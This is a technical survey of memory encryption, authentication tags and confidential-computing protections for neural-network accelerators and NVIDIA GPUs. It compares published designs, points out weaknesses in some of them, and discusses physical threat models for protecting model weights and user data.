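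SquareLoop, described by Strzeszynski and colleagues, extends the search to rectangular blocks, such as the 2 × 2 blocks in the grid. *SecureLoop* cannot produce these blocks because it flattens a tile into a sequence of values and cuts that sequence into equal pieces. SquareLoop also accounts for DRAM delivering data in whole lines, for example of 64 bytes, and determines where recomputing the tags is worth the extra pass.

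On an Eyeriss-like accelerator, SquareLoop's schedules for ResNet18 were 1.32 times as fast as *SecureLoop*'s. On three simulated accelerators, Strzeszynski and colleagues also compared SquareLoop with recomputing the tags after every layer. With SquareLoop, ResNet18 ran 1.03 to 1.08 times as fast, and MobileNetV3 1.69 to 1.82 times. MobileNetV3 benefits more because it does less arithmetic per byte, so the accelerator cannot hide the extra memory traffic behind computation.

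The researchers checked the tool against a detailed hardware simulation of their own chip, and the tool's predicted running times were about 7% too low. They tested only one convolutional layer, so the results for whole networks are less certain.

### One tag for a whole layer

An accelerator can avoid storing tags in DRAM if it checks a whole layer at once. Shrivastava and Sarangi's *Securator* computes a 32-byte tag for every 64-byte block that crosses the bus. The chip then XORs these tags into a few registers, each of which holds a running total.

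Suppose a layer writes a partial sum with tag *t*<sub>1</sub>, reads it back, and then writes the final value with tag *t*<sub>2</sub>. The next layer reads the final value. The chip keeps three totals:

- writes: *W* = *t*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *t*<sub>2</sub>
- reads by the same layer: *R* = *t*<sub>1</sub>
- first reads by the next layer: *F* = *t*<sub>2</sub>

If nobody has changed the data, *W* = *R* ⊕ *F*. An altered or outdated block would have a different tag, so the two sides would not match. The order of the reads does not matter, so the two layers can use different tiles.

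The drawback is that the chip detects tampering only after the next layer has read the entire feature map, so it must hold back the final result until the last check finishes.

*Securator* also seems to have a gap in how it handles data that the chip reads several times, such as a layer's input. Two identical tags cancel out under XOR, so the total should be zero after an even number of reads and the original tag after an odd number. If an adversary returns the correct block on the first of three reads and the same altered block on the other two, the two wrong tags also cancel out, and the total is still correct. This is an inference from the published description, not a demonstrated attack.

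Shrivastava and Sarangi simulated a small NPU running image-recognition networks, an image generator and a basic transformer. *Securator* was 20.56% faster than TNPU, the design that keeps its version numbers in a table. They also found *GuardNN* to be much slower than its designers reported, but they simulated it with a tag for every 64 bytes and no on-chip cache for tags. *GuardNN* recommends tagging larger blocks, so this result is weak evidence of how fast the design can be.

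### SeDA and its criticism of Securator

*SeDA* also XORs the tags of a layer into one, but it first chooses blocks that fit the tiles, using *SecureLoop*'s search. Its 2026 successor, *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, replaces the search with a formula. If two tiles have lengths *l*<sub>1</sub> and *l*<sub>2</sub> in some dimension and overlap by *l*<sub>12</sub>, the block length in that dimension is the greatest common divisor of

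*l*<sub>1</sub> − *l*<sub>12</sub>, *l*<sub>2</sub> − *l*<sub>12</sub> and *l*<sub>12</sub>

For the first pair of tiles in the grid, the lengths are 4 and 6 and the overlap is 4. The greatest common divisor of 0, 2 and 4 is 2, which gives the same 2 × 2 blocks as before.

Both papers criticise *Securator* for ignoring how tiles overlap. The criticism is partly justified, because a chip that reads overlapping data twice also has to compute its tags twice. The successor adds that using different tiles in consecutive layers could cause false alarms. *Securator* tries to prevent this by counting only the first time the next layer reads each block, so the chip has to identify which reads are the first.

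*SeDA* also criticises XOR for ignoring order, which would let an adversary swap two tiles in a layer without changing the total. This would be true if each tag covered only the data, but *Securator*'s tags also include the layer, the feature map and the block's position, so a swapped block would have a different tag. *SeDA* proposes including much the same information as a defence.

*SeDA* and its successor report the same simulations of two accelerators, one based on Google's first TPU and the other on a Samsung phone NPU. The simulated accelerators ran 13 networks for tasks including image recognition, speech and recommendations. The table shows the average slowdown.

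| Protection | Server chip | Phone chip |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity tree, 64-byte blocks | 22.0% | 21.1% |
| Integrity tree, 512-byte blocks | 8.5% | 5.8% |
| *MGX*, 64-byte blocks | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| *MGX*, 512-byte blocks | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| *SeDA* | Under 1% | Almost none |

With 64-byte blocks, *MGX* increased memory traffic by about 12.5%, as expected for 8-byte tags. *SeDA* increased it by 0.12% on the server chip and 0.03% on the phone chip. *SeDA* also reports that its memory-access energy rose by less than 1.6%, compared with about 13% for *MGX* with 64-byte blocks.

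Based on these figures, it seems that tags can add almost no overhead for networks with a fixed schedule. *SeDA* also proposes a single tag for all the weights of a model, which the chip checks at the end of an inference. This would suit a dense language model, but a mixture of experts reads only some of its weights, so it would need at least one tag per expert.

### How many AES engines a chip needs

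An AES engine that processes 16 bytes per cycle at 1 GHz can encrypt 16 GB/s. NVIDIA lists a bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s for the GDDR7 memory of its RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell workstation card, so encrypting all traffic at that rate would take 112 engines. An accelerator with 8 TB/s of HBM bandwidth would need 500 engines.

An engine that also computes tags needs a second circuit, a Galois-field multiplier. *SecureLoop* reports that a fast engine of this kind has about 139,000 logic gates and uses 223 picojoules per 16-byte block in 40 nm technology, which is several generations old. The table applies these figures to three types of memory.

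| Memory | Bandwidth | Engines | Gates | Power with 40 nm engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR7 on the workstation card | 1,792 GB/s | 112 | 16 million | 25 W |
| HBM at 8 TB/s | 8,000 GB/s | 500 | 69 million | 111 W |
| HBM on Rubin | 22,000 GB/s | 1,375 | 191 million | 306 W |

The engines would take up only a small part of a large chip's area. A logic gate is usually counted as four transistors, so 500 engines would need about 280 million, while NVIDIA's Blackwell data-centre GPU has 208 billion. Power is a more serious problem, although engines made with current technology would use much less than the table indicates.

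Small chips, by contrast, need few engines but have little room for them. Three fast engines, one each for weights, inputs and outputs, would increase the number of logic gates in Eyeriss by about 35%. Smaller engines do not necessarily save space. Lee and colleagues found that 30 of the smallest engines performed about as well as one medium-sized engine but took up ten times the area.

They also found that once the AES engines limit the flow of data, adding arithmetic units or using faster DRAM barely helps. It was often better to shrink the on-chip buffer and use the space for a faster AES engine.

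The size of the authentication blocks matters here too. Strzeszynski and colleagues assume that a block cannot be split between engines. In their test on one layer of MobileNetV3, blocks chosen for a single engine were so large that additional engines soon went unused, and the layer always took at least 3.1 times as long as it did without protection. With smaller blocks, 32 engines removed almost all the overhead.

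Lee, Das and colleagues (2026) continue this work on reducing the overhead of encryption and tags together in *Securing DNN Acceleration From Off-Chip Memory Vulnerabilities With Low-Overhead Authenticated Encryption*.

### Getting more pad from one engine

In counter mode, the chip normally runs AES once for every 16 bytes to produce a new pad. To avoid adding AES engines, *SeDA* runs AES once for a larger block of data and derives all the pads for that block from the result.

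*SeDA* rejects the simplest method, using the same pad for every 16-byte piece, because the most common ciphertext in a block would probably be an encrypted zero, which equals the pad.

*SeDA* therefore XORs the shared pad with a different round key for each piece. AES derives these keys from its main key, one for each round. The engine computes them anyway, so the design needs only some extra XOR gates. In simulations, its area and power stayed almost constant as bandwidth increased, while those of ordinary engines grew in proportion to bandwidth.

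The successor's security argument holds for each pad on its own, because the shared pad looks random and XORing a random-looking value with a fixed secret gives another random-looking value. But an observer sees all the pieces of a block together, and the pads of any two pieces differ only by the XOR of their round keys, which is the same throughout memory. In the following single-byte example, the round keys are 2F and 58, and both pieces of data are zero.

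| | First block of data | Second block of data |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pad | 91 | 4C |
| First piece, encrypted with pad ⊕ 2F | BE | 63 |
| Second piece, encrypted with pad ⊕ 58 | C9 | 14 |
| XOR of the two ciphertexts | 77 | 77 |

The shared pad cancels out, and the result is always 2F ⊕ 58 = 77. An observer who sees 77 unusually often can guess that it comes from pairs of zeros. They can then remove the difference between the pads, leaving the shared pad that *SeDA* was designed to avoid.

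The XOR of two consecutive round keys would reveal even more. In AES-128, a round key consists of four words *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the next one is

*a*′ = *a* ⊕ *g*(*d*), *b*′ = *b* ⊕ *a*′, *c*′ = *c* ⊕ *b*′, *d*′ = *d* ⊕ *c*′

where *g* is a public function that anyone can reverse. XORing the two round keys therefore gives the four words *g*(*d*), *a*′, *b*′ and *c*′. An observer can work out *d* from the first word and then *a*, *b* and *c* from the others. AES's key expansion also runs backwards, so one complete round key gives the main key. Two neighbouring pieces of zeros could be enough to decrypt the entire memory.

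The successor XORs the pad with combinations of round keys instead of single round keys, which makes the main key harder to calculate. It reports 1,024 combinations for AES-128. However, the XOR of any two combinations is also one of the 1,024, so an observer could still look for differences that occur too often.

These weaknesses follow from the published formulas, and neither paper addresses them. Until someone shows how to avoid them, a designer should not rely on this method to replace the hundreds of engines that an accelerator with HBM needs.

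### Encrypting only the important weights

Encrypting less data also reduces the number of engines needed. In *SEALing Neural Network Models in Encrypted Deep Learning Accelerators*, the 2021 version of the earlier *SEALing* preprint, Zuo, Hua and colleagues simulated a GPU with six AES engines of 8 GB/s each. Its memory could deliver more than three times as much data as the engines could encrypt, and encrypting all the data increased inference time by 39% to 60%.

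SEAL encrypts only the weights that seem to matter most, along with the matching parts of the feature maps. It fully encrypts the first two convolutional layers, the last one and the final fully connected layers. In each remaining convolutional layer, it adds up the absolute values of the weights that apply to each input channel (one image in the input stack), then encrypts the weights and feature map data for the half of the channels with the largest sums.

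The feature maps need encryption because an observer who knew a layer's input and output could calculate the weights. Suppose a layer has two input channels, *X*<sub>0</sub> and *X*<sub>1</sub>, and SEAL encrypts only the first. One output channel is

*Y* = *X*<sub>0</sub> ∗ *w*<sub>0</sub> + *X*<sub>1</sub> ∗ *w*<sub>1</sub>

where ∗ stands for convolution. If *Y* is not encrypted, the observer knows everything except *X*<sub>0</sub> and *w*<sub>0</sub>. They can calculate the product *X*<sub>0</sub> ∗ *w*<sub>0</sub>, but Zuo and colleagues argue that they can't separate its two factors. This holds for a single equation, but it is not a proof. The weights stay the same for every input, so an observer can collect many such products with the same *w*<sub>0</sub> and look for the factor they share.

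### Retraining a partial model

Zuo and colleagues tested whether an attacker could fill in the missing weights by training. They used three networks that sort small images into ten categories. The attacker knew the architecture and had 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set. They generated another 40,000 images and used the victim's network to label them. They then kept the known weights fixed, started the unknown ones at random values and trained the network.

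| Share of weights encrypted | Accuracy of the attacker's network |
|---|---|
| None | About 94% |
| 20% | About 80% |
| 40% or more | About 75% |
| All | About 75% |

An attacker can therefore retrain a partial model, but with at least 40% of the weights encrypted, the known weights gave no advantage over training from scratch. The researchers also used the retrained models to create altered images meant to fool the victim's network. For this attack, 50% of the weights had to be encrypted to remove the advantage, so they chose 50% for SEAL.

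The test probably understates what a skilled attacker could do. Zuo and colleagues suggest that keeping the stolen weights fixed may have disturbed the training, since some partial copies did worse than copies made without stolen weights. An attacker could let training adjust the known weights instead of keeping them fixed. They might also have more images, or a public model from which the victim's was fine-tuned. The secret would then be how the victim's weights differ from the public ones, and the largest weights are not necessarily the ones that differ most.

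SEAL cut inference time by 26% to 28% compared with full encryption. At 8 TB/s, encrypting half the data would still take about 250 engines. The unencrypted half also includes parts of the feature maps, which are computed from the user's input. SEAL's designers wanted to protect the model, so they did not test how much of an input, such as a medical scan, an observer could reconstruct from the unencrypted channels. Strzeszynski and colleagues conclude that methods like this can complement full authenticated encryption but cannot replace it.

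### Shuffling the weights

A designer could also leave all the weights unencrypted but store them in a secret order. The chip would need only the key to the order and a circuit to undo the shuffle, with no AES engine for the weights. The protection would depend on what the chip shuffles.

Shuffling whole filters can be useless as protection. If the chip reorders the 128 filters of one layer and reorders the next layer's input channels to match, the network computes exactly the same results. An attacker can therefore use the shuffled copy without finding the original order among the 128!, or about 10<sup>215</sup>, possible orders.

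Shuffling the individual weights within a layer would break the copy. The attacker would still know every value, though, and could use them in several ways:

- If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, most weights have probably changed only slightly. The attacker can look for values close to the public ones and recover much of the order.
- If the attacker can load a model of their own under the same shuffle, they can fill it with recognisable values and see where each one goes.
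- If the chip fetches the weights one by one in their original order, the addresses reveal the shuffle. It has to read a whole tile in a fixed order and rearrange it on the chip.

An attacker who recovers only part of the order could try retraining the rest, as in the SEAL experiment. Shuffling protects the user's data only if the chip also shuffles feature maps, and even then, an observer could tell when two scans contain the same values if the shuffle is fixed.

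## Which memory can be trusted without encryption

Designers can avoid the overhead of encryption and authentication tags by treating some memory as part of the chip. NVIDIA does this with the HBM in its Hopper data-centre GPUs, which holds weights and user data in plaintext. The HBM is considered safe because reaching the wires inside the package takes great skill and will probably destroy the chip. This argument is convincing if the attacker is a technician with a few minutes beside the server, but less so if the attacker is a laboratory with many GPUs to practise on. In either case, the weights usually pass through ordinary server memory on their way to the GPU, and that memory is much easier to attack.

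### What a closed package protects

A closed package protects more than encryption does. Someone outside it can't see the data or addresses, and can't alter, move or replay anything on the wires, so the chip needs no tags or version numbers. Encrypted memory on the circuit board still reveals the access pattern and, without tags, lets an adversary change the data. But the package loses all its protection if someone probes the wires inside.

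| What the adversary tries | Plaintext HBM, package closed | Plaintext HBM, wires probed | Memory on the board, encrypted without tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the data | Fails | Works | Fails, except that deterministic encryption shows repeated values |
| Read the addresses | Fails | Works | Works |
| Alter the data | Fails | Works | Works, but the result may be noise |
| Replay old data | Fails | Works | Works if the chip stores no version numbers of its own |

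Lee, Ashok and colleagues note that some GPU threat models give HBM the same level of trust as the processor die, because bus snooping and tampering do not apply to memory in the same package. But they also describe microprobing, an invasive attack that can read chosen memory locations or the signals on a chip's internal buses. Memory in the package is therefore very hard but not impossible to reach, roughly like the inside of the processor.

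The best argument for leaving HBM unencrypted is probably that an attacker who could probe anything in the package might go straight for the processor die, where the data has to be in plaintext. Most secure-accelerator designs already assume that nobody can probe the die. But the wires between dies are larger than those inside a processor and carry the data in a more orderly form, so they are probably the easier target.

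### How well the argument holds

The case for trusting HBM depends on the number of wires, the difficulty of opening the package and the cost of encryption.

The eight HBM stacks of a B200 have 8,192 data wires between them, but an attacker may not need to tap them all. TEE.fail observed a single memory channel and used the operating system to steer the targeted data through it. That would be harder on a GPU in confidential mode, because the driver that manages its memory runs inside the customer's protected virtual machine. Without steering, an attacker who tapped one 64-wire channel would see about 1/128 of the traffic. That could be enough to read part of someone's prompt but not to copy a model, unless the attacker also tapped other channels or other GPUs running the same weights.

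The large number of wires protects a model better from theft than from tampering. Sabotage could require access to fewer wires, since flipping one well-chosen bit can ruin some language models. But the attacker would have to flip that bit at exactly the right moment and get past the memory's error correction.

A stronger argument is that the package is hard to open. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, treat removing the package's cover to probe HBM as out of scope for NVIDIA's confidential computing. They explain that modern GPUs have dense connections under several protective layers, so an attempt is difficult and likely to damage the silicon permanently. This is an expert judgement, and they give no measured failure rate.

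Damage matters because DRAM loses its contents without power. After the attacker opens the package and attaches the probes, the GPU must still work, pass attestation and receive the weights. A failed attempt breaks the GPU and yields no data, but someone with many GPUs can keep trying. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, 45 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. All copies of a model have the same weights, so one success may be enough. Someone who wants a particular patient's scan can't retry this way, because they need a working probe on the machine that processes the scan while the scan is in its memory.

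Attestation would probably not reveal that a GPU's package had been opened. Gu and colleagues describe the attestation report as a signed list of measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, and a probe that only reads data would not change either one.

At 16 GB/s per AES engine, encrypting HBM at full speed would take about 500 engines for 8 TB/s and 1,375 for Rubin. NVIDIA already encrypts other fast connections. Its description of the Rubin platform lists NVLink, the company's link between GPUs, among the encrypted connections and gives its bandwidth as 3.6 TB/s per GPU. Encrypting NVLink at that speed would take 225 engines, about a sixth of what Rubin's HBM would need. The amount of hardware required is therefore a good reason to skip HBM encryption if the risk is small, but it does not make encryption impossible.

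### Keeping the host out of plaintext memory

Even when the package is closed, software on the host can try to read the GPU's memory through the GPU itself. In confidential mode, an NVIDIA GPU therefore sets aside most of its memory as a protected region and blocks the host from it with a firewall. The arithmetic units can work only inside this region. Copy engines, the circuits that move data in and out, encrypt everything they copy to unprotected memory.

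Gu and colleagues tested part of the firewall on an H100, a Hopper GPU. They tried to read all of the roughly 4.2 million 4-byte positions in the 16 MB window through which a host normally reaches the GPU's control registers. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned non-zero values. With it on, 1,042 reads did, or about 0.02%. The researchers could not tell whether these registers reveal anything useful, because NVIDIA does not publish what they do.

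After a reset, the GPU deletes its session keys and wipes any data left over from earlier work before the host can see its memory. This prevents the simplest form of cold-boot attack, but it does not encrypt the memory cells. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adds that confidential mode disables the JTAG debugging port and the kind of performance counters that Hu and colleagues used in their architecture attack.

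None of these measures is aimed at Rowhammer, which a closed package does not stop either.

### Which products encrypt their memory

The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition uses GDDR7 chips on the circuit board instead of HBM, so NVIDIA cannot rely on the package to protect them. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), this card encrypts all transactions between the GPU and its external video memory in confidential mode. The notes describe the same mode for the HBM-based B200 but include no similar statement about encrypting its memory traffic.

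| GPU | Memory | Encryption of memory traffic | Tags and freshness for memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | HBM | No | Relies on the package |
| B200 (Blackwell) | HBM | None listed | None listed |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server | GDDR7 | Yes | None listed |
| Rubin | HBM4 | None listed | None listed |

"None listed" means that NVIDIA's release notes or its list of Rubin's protections do not mention the feature. The GPU may still have it.

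The release notes for the RTX PRO 6000 do not name the encryption mode either, so customers cannot tell whether an attacker could build a dictionary of ciphertexts, alter data or replay old data.

Nertney and Mandakolathur list data rollback and replay among the attacks that NVIDIA's confidential computing should resist. The mechanism they describe protects messages between the CPU and the GPU, but they do not extend it to data that the GPU writes to its own memory and reads back later.

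NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, encrypts the links between GPUs, the links between CPUs and GPUs, and PCIe. VentureBeat's report that the rack encrypts every bus is broader than NVIDIA's list, which does not name the HBM4 interface. On its product page, NVIDIA also describes the rack as protecting the GPU's memory, which could mean either encryption or a firewall around plaintext memory.

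Less is clear about Google's TPUs. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the newsletter writer elsiejang1 reports a statement from an October 2025 workshop that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing on the accelerator itself. The statement is second-hand, and it doesn't settle whether TPUs encrypt their memory, because a chip can do that without offering a full TEE.

### Following a model into the package

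Suppose a company licenses its scan-reading model to a hospital, which runs it on an on-site server. The company wants to keep the weights secret from the hospital, and the hospital wants to keep its scans secret from everyone else. The company delivers the weights encrypted and, once attestation succeeds, sends the key to a protected virtual machine on the server's CPU. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights.

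The weights are now in the server's main memory, where the CPU encrypts them with AES-XTS. The GPU cannot read this memory directly, so the virtual machine encrypts the weights again with a session key it shares with the GPU, and puts them in a staging buffer that the host can also read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks its tag, decrypts it and writes the plaintext to HBM.

| Where the data is | What protects it | Altered data detected | Old data detected |
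|---|---|---|---|
| Server memory | AES-XTS in the CPU | Only with optional tags | No |
| Staging buffer and PCIe | AES-GCM | Yes | Yes |
| HBM on a Hopper GPU | Closed package and firewall | No separate check | No separate check |
| NVLink between Hopper GPUs | No encryption | Not documented | Not documented |
| NVLink between Blackwell or Rubin GPUs | Encryption | Not documented | Not documented |

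AES-GCM combines counter-mode encryption with an authentication tag. It needs an initialization vector, a number that never repeats under the same key and serves the same purpose as a version number in memory encryption. The sender and receiver count messages separately. If an adversary replays message 480 when the receiver's count is at 501, the receiver checks the message with 501 and the tag does not match.

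Freshness is much easier to guarantee on a link than in memory. Messages on a link arrive once and in order, so one counter per direction is enough. Rubin's 288 GB of HBM contains 4.5 billion blocks of 64 bytes, and the GPU can reread any of them at any time. This difference helps explain why NVIDIA can protect PCIe transfers against replay while current servers don't protect their main memory against it.

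AES-GCM needs a new number for each encryption under the same key, and these numbers eventually run out. NVIDIA's software can normally replace the key first, but the August 2025 release notes list key replacement as unsupported in a mode that connects eight Hopper GPUs. When the numbers run out in this mode, transfers fail and the application crashes, which is safer than repeating a pad. In the same notes, NVIDIA warns that someone with physical access could collect ciphertext and try to break it or the key, and recommends restarting the virtual machine to get new keys.

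### What encrypted transfers still reveal

Gu and colleagues identified six kinds of data transfer between the CPU and an H100, and found that protection varies among them. In the channel the driver uses to send management commands, the commands are encrypted, but most of the information about the queue is not. A hostile host can see when the driver issues commands, and may also be able to reorder, repeat or suppress them by changing the queue's pointers.

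Gu and colleagues also recorded 4,394 memory transfers through the GPU's management processor. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so an observer might learn something about a transfer's size from its timing. They recommend making all these transfers take the same time or adding random delays.

These leaks are far less serious than exposing plaintext weights on PCIe, and the researchers did not recover a model or a prompt from them. They could not fully analyse the path that carries most user data because the CUDA software that controls it is closed-source. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

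A newer method would let the GPU and the virtual machine exchange data directly, with the hardware encrypting the PCIe link. This would remove the staging buffer and some of the software that decides what to encrypt. Gu and colleagues note that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still used staging buffers as of version 590 of NVIDIA's driver. Linux gained initial support for the method in February 2026, and NVIDIA lists the method among the Rubin rack's protections.

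### Data that leaves the package again

A model too large for one GPU's memory is split across several GPUs, which exchange feature maps. On Hopper, the feature maps cross NVLink in plaintext, which Gu and colleagues attribute to performance concerns. An adversary who could tap the links or switches between GPUs would see intermediate results computed from users' prompts without opening any GPU's package. The closed package therefore protects much less when a model runs on eight Hopper GPUs than on one.

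NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026) describes confidential computing with encrypted NVLink on up to eight Blackwell GPUs (B200 or B300). In the company's test of a Qwen model with 397 billion weights on a B300 system, confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. NVIDIA attributes most of the slowdown to the secure submission of work to the GPU and to slower transfers from the CPU. The test did not measure how much encrypting the HBM would reduce throughput.

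Rubin adds a reason for data to leave the package. Its GPUs share an address space with the Vera CPU, so software can move part of the KV cache from HBM to the CPU's memory when space runs short. That memory is up to 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X on removable modules, which, unlike soldered LPDDR, have a connector where someone might insert an interposer. NVIDIA says Vera supports confidential computing and the link between CPU and GPU is encrypted, but its list of protections does not specify how the CPU encrypts the LPDDR5X or whether it would detect an old KV cache entry being replayed.

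### What NVIDIA promises

Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as one of NVIDIA's three main goals, meaning that interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data or code. They put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. They do not say exactly where one category ends and the other begins, but opening a GPU package to probe HBM is clearly a sophisticated attack.

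NVIDIA's encryption supports this goal for PCIe. DDR memory, however, belongs to the CPU, and Nertney and Mandakolathur leave its protection to the CPU vendors. NVIDIA therefore aims to stop DDR5 interposers but relies on Intel and AMD, which exclude physical attacks from their threat models. TEE.fail used such an interposer to steal keys that allowed GPU applications to pass attestation while running without protection.

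This makes the debate about HBM less urgent for anyone deploying a model today. Encrypting HBM would be more valuable if server memory were secure and the GPU package were the weakest remaining point.

### Who could get at the hardware

An insider at a data centre may have only minutes alone with a server. That is enough time to fit a memory interposer like the one in DDRop, but hardly enough to take a GPU away, open its package, connect probes and return it in working order. Colleagues would also probably notice the missing GPU. A closed package combined with ordinary building security therefore protects well against insiders.

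Someone who tampers with hardware during shipping has more time and can work in a laboratory. Nertney and Mandakolathur argue that hardware vendors give customers ways to detect meaningful changes made in transit. These methods check the GPU's built-in key and its firmware, which would expose a counterfeit chip or malicious software. But a passive probe has no firmware for the GPU to measure. Physical inspection, perhaps with X-rays, might find the probe, though most customers are not equipped for this.

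A state could seize a whole data centre and have both the laboratory and the GPUs to practise on. What it gains depends on whether the machines keep running. A GPU destroys its session keys when it resets or the virtual machine shuts down. If the power goes off during the seizure, the HBM soon loses the weights too. The disks contain only ciphertext if the model's owner encrypted the model before storing it. To load the model again, the state would need the key from the owner, who can refuse once they learn of the seizure. A state that secretly takes control of a running data centre is a much greater danger, because the owner's key server would keep approving the machines there.

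### Guards instead of encryption

Vendors argue that data centre operators can keep attackers away from the hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention restricted entry, vetted technicians and isolated management networks, but say the highest level of trust requires more. Guards and cameras protect all the equipment, including unencrypted links. They don't reduce bandwidth, and an operator can improve them without waiting years for a new chip.

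The argument works if the customer trusts whoever runs the building and fears only intruders or other customers. De Meulemeester and colleagues objected after DDRop that it works badly if the operator is the adversary, and NVIDIA's own marketing supports their objection. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes model owners who cannot trust the administrators of the machines that run their models. NVIDIA also offers a "bare-metal" version for AI companies that want full control of dedicated machines without having to trust the infrastructure provider.

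The conflict is sharpest when the customer owns the server. NVIDIA promises that its 2026 design for running proprietary models on customers' own machines will protect the model from the infrastructure, the data owner and the platform's operator. In the earlier example, the hospital is all three, and it also employs the guards and can open the server at any time. The design's example configuration uses the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, whose memory chips are on the circuit board. Here memory encryption has to replace physical security, so the lack of published details about tags and freshness is a serious gap.

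Some security modules used by banks have tamper-responding enclosures, which surround the circuits with a mesh of fine wires and erase the keys if someone cuts it. A similar enclosure could protect a server's memory modules and NVLink connections as well as its GPUs. A large server would be harder to enclose than a small module, because technicians need to replace faulty parts and the cooling has to pass through the enclosure. The model's owner would also have to trust whoever installs the enclosure.
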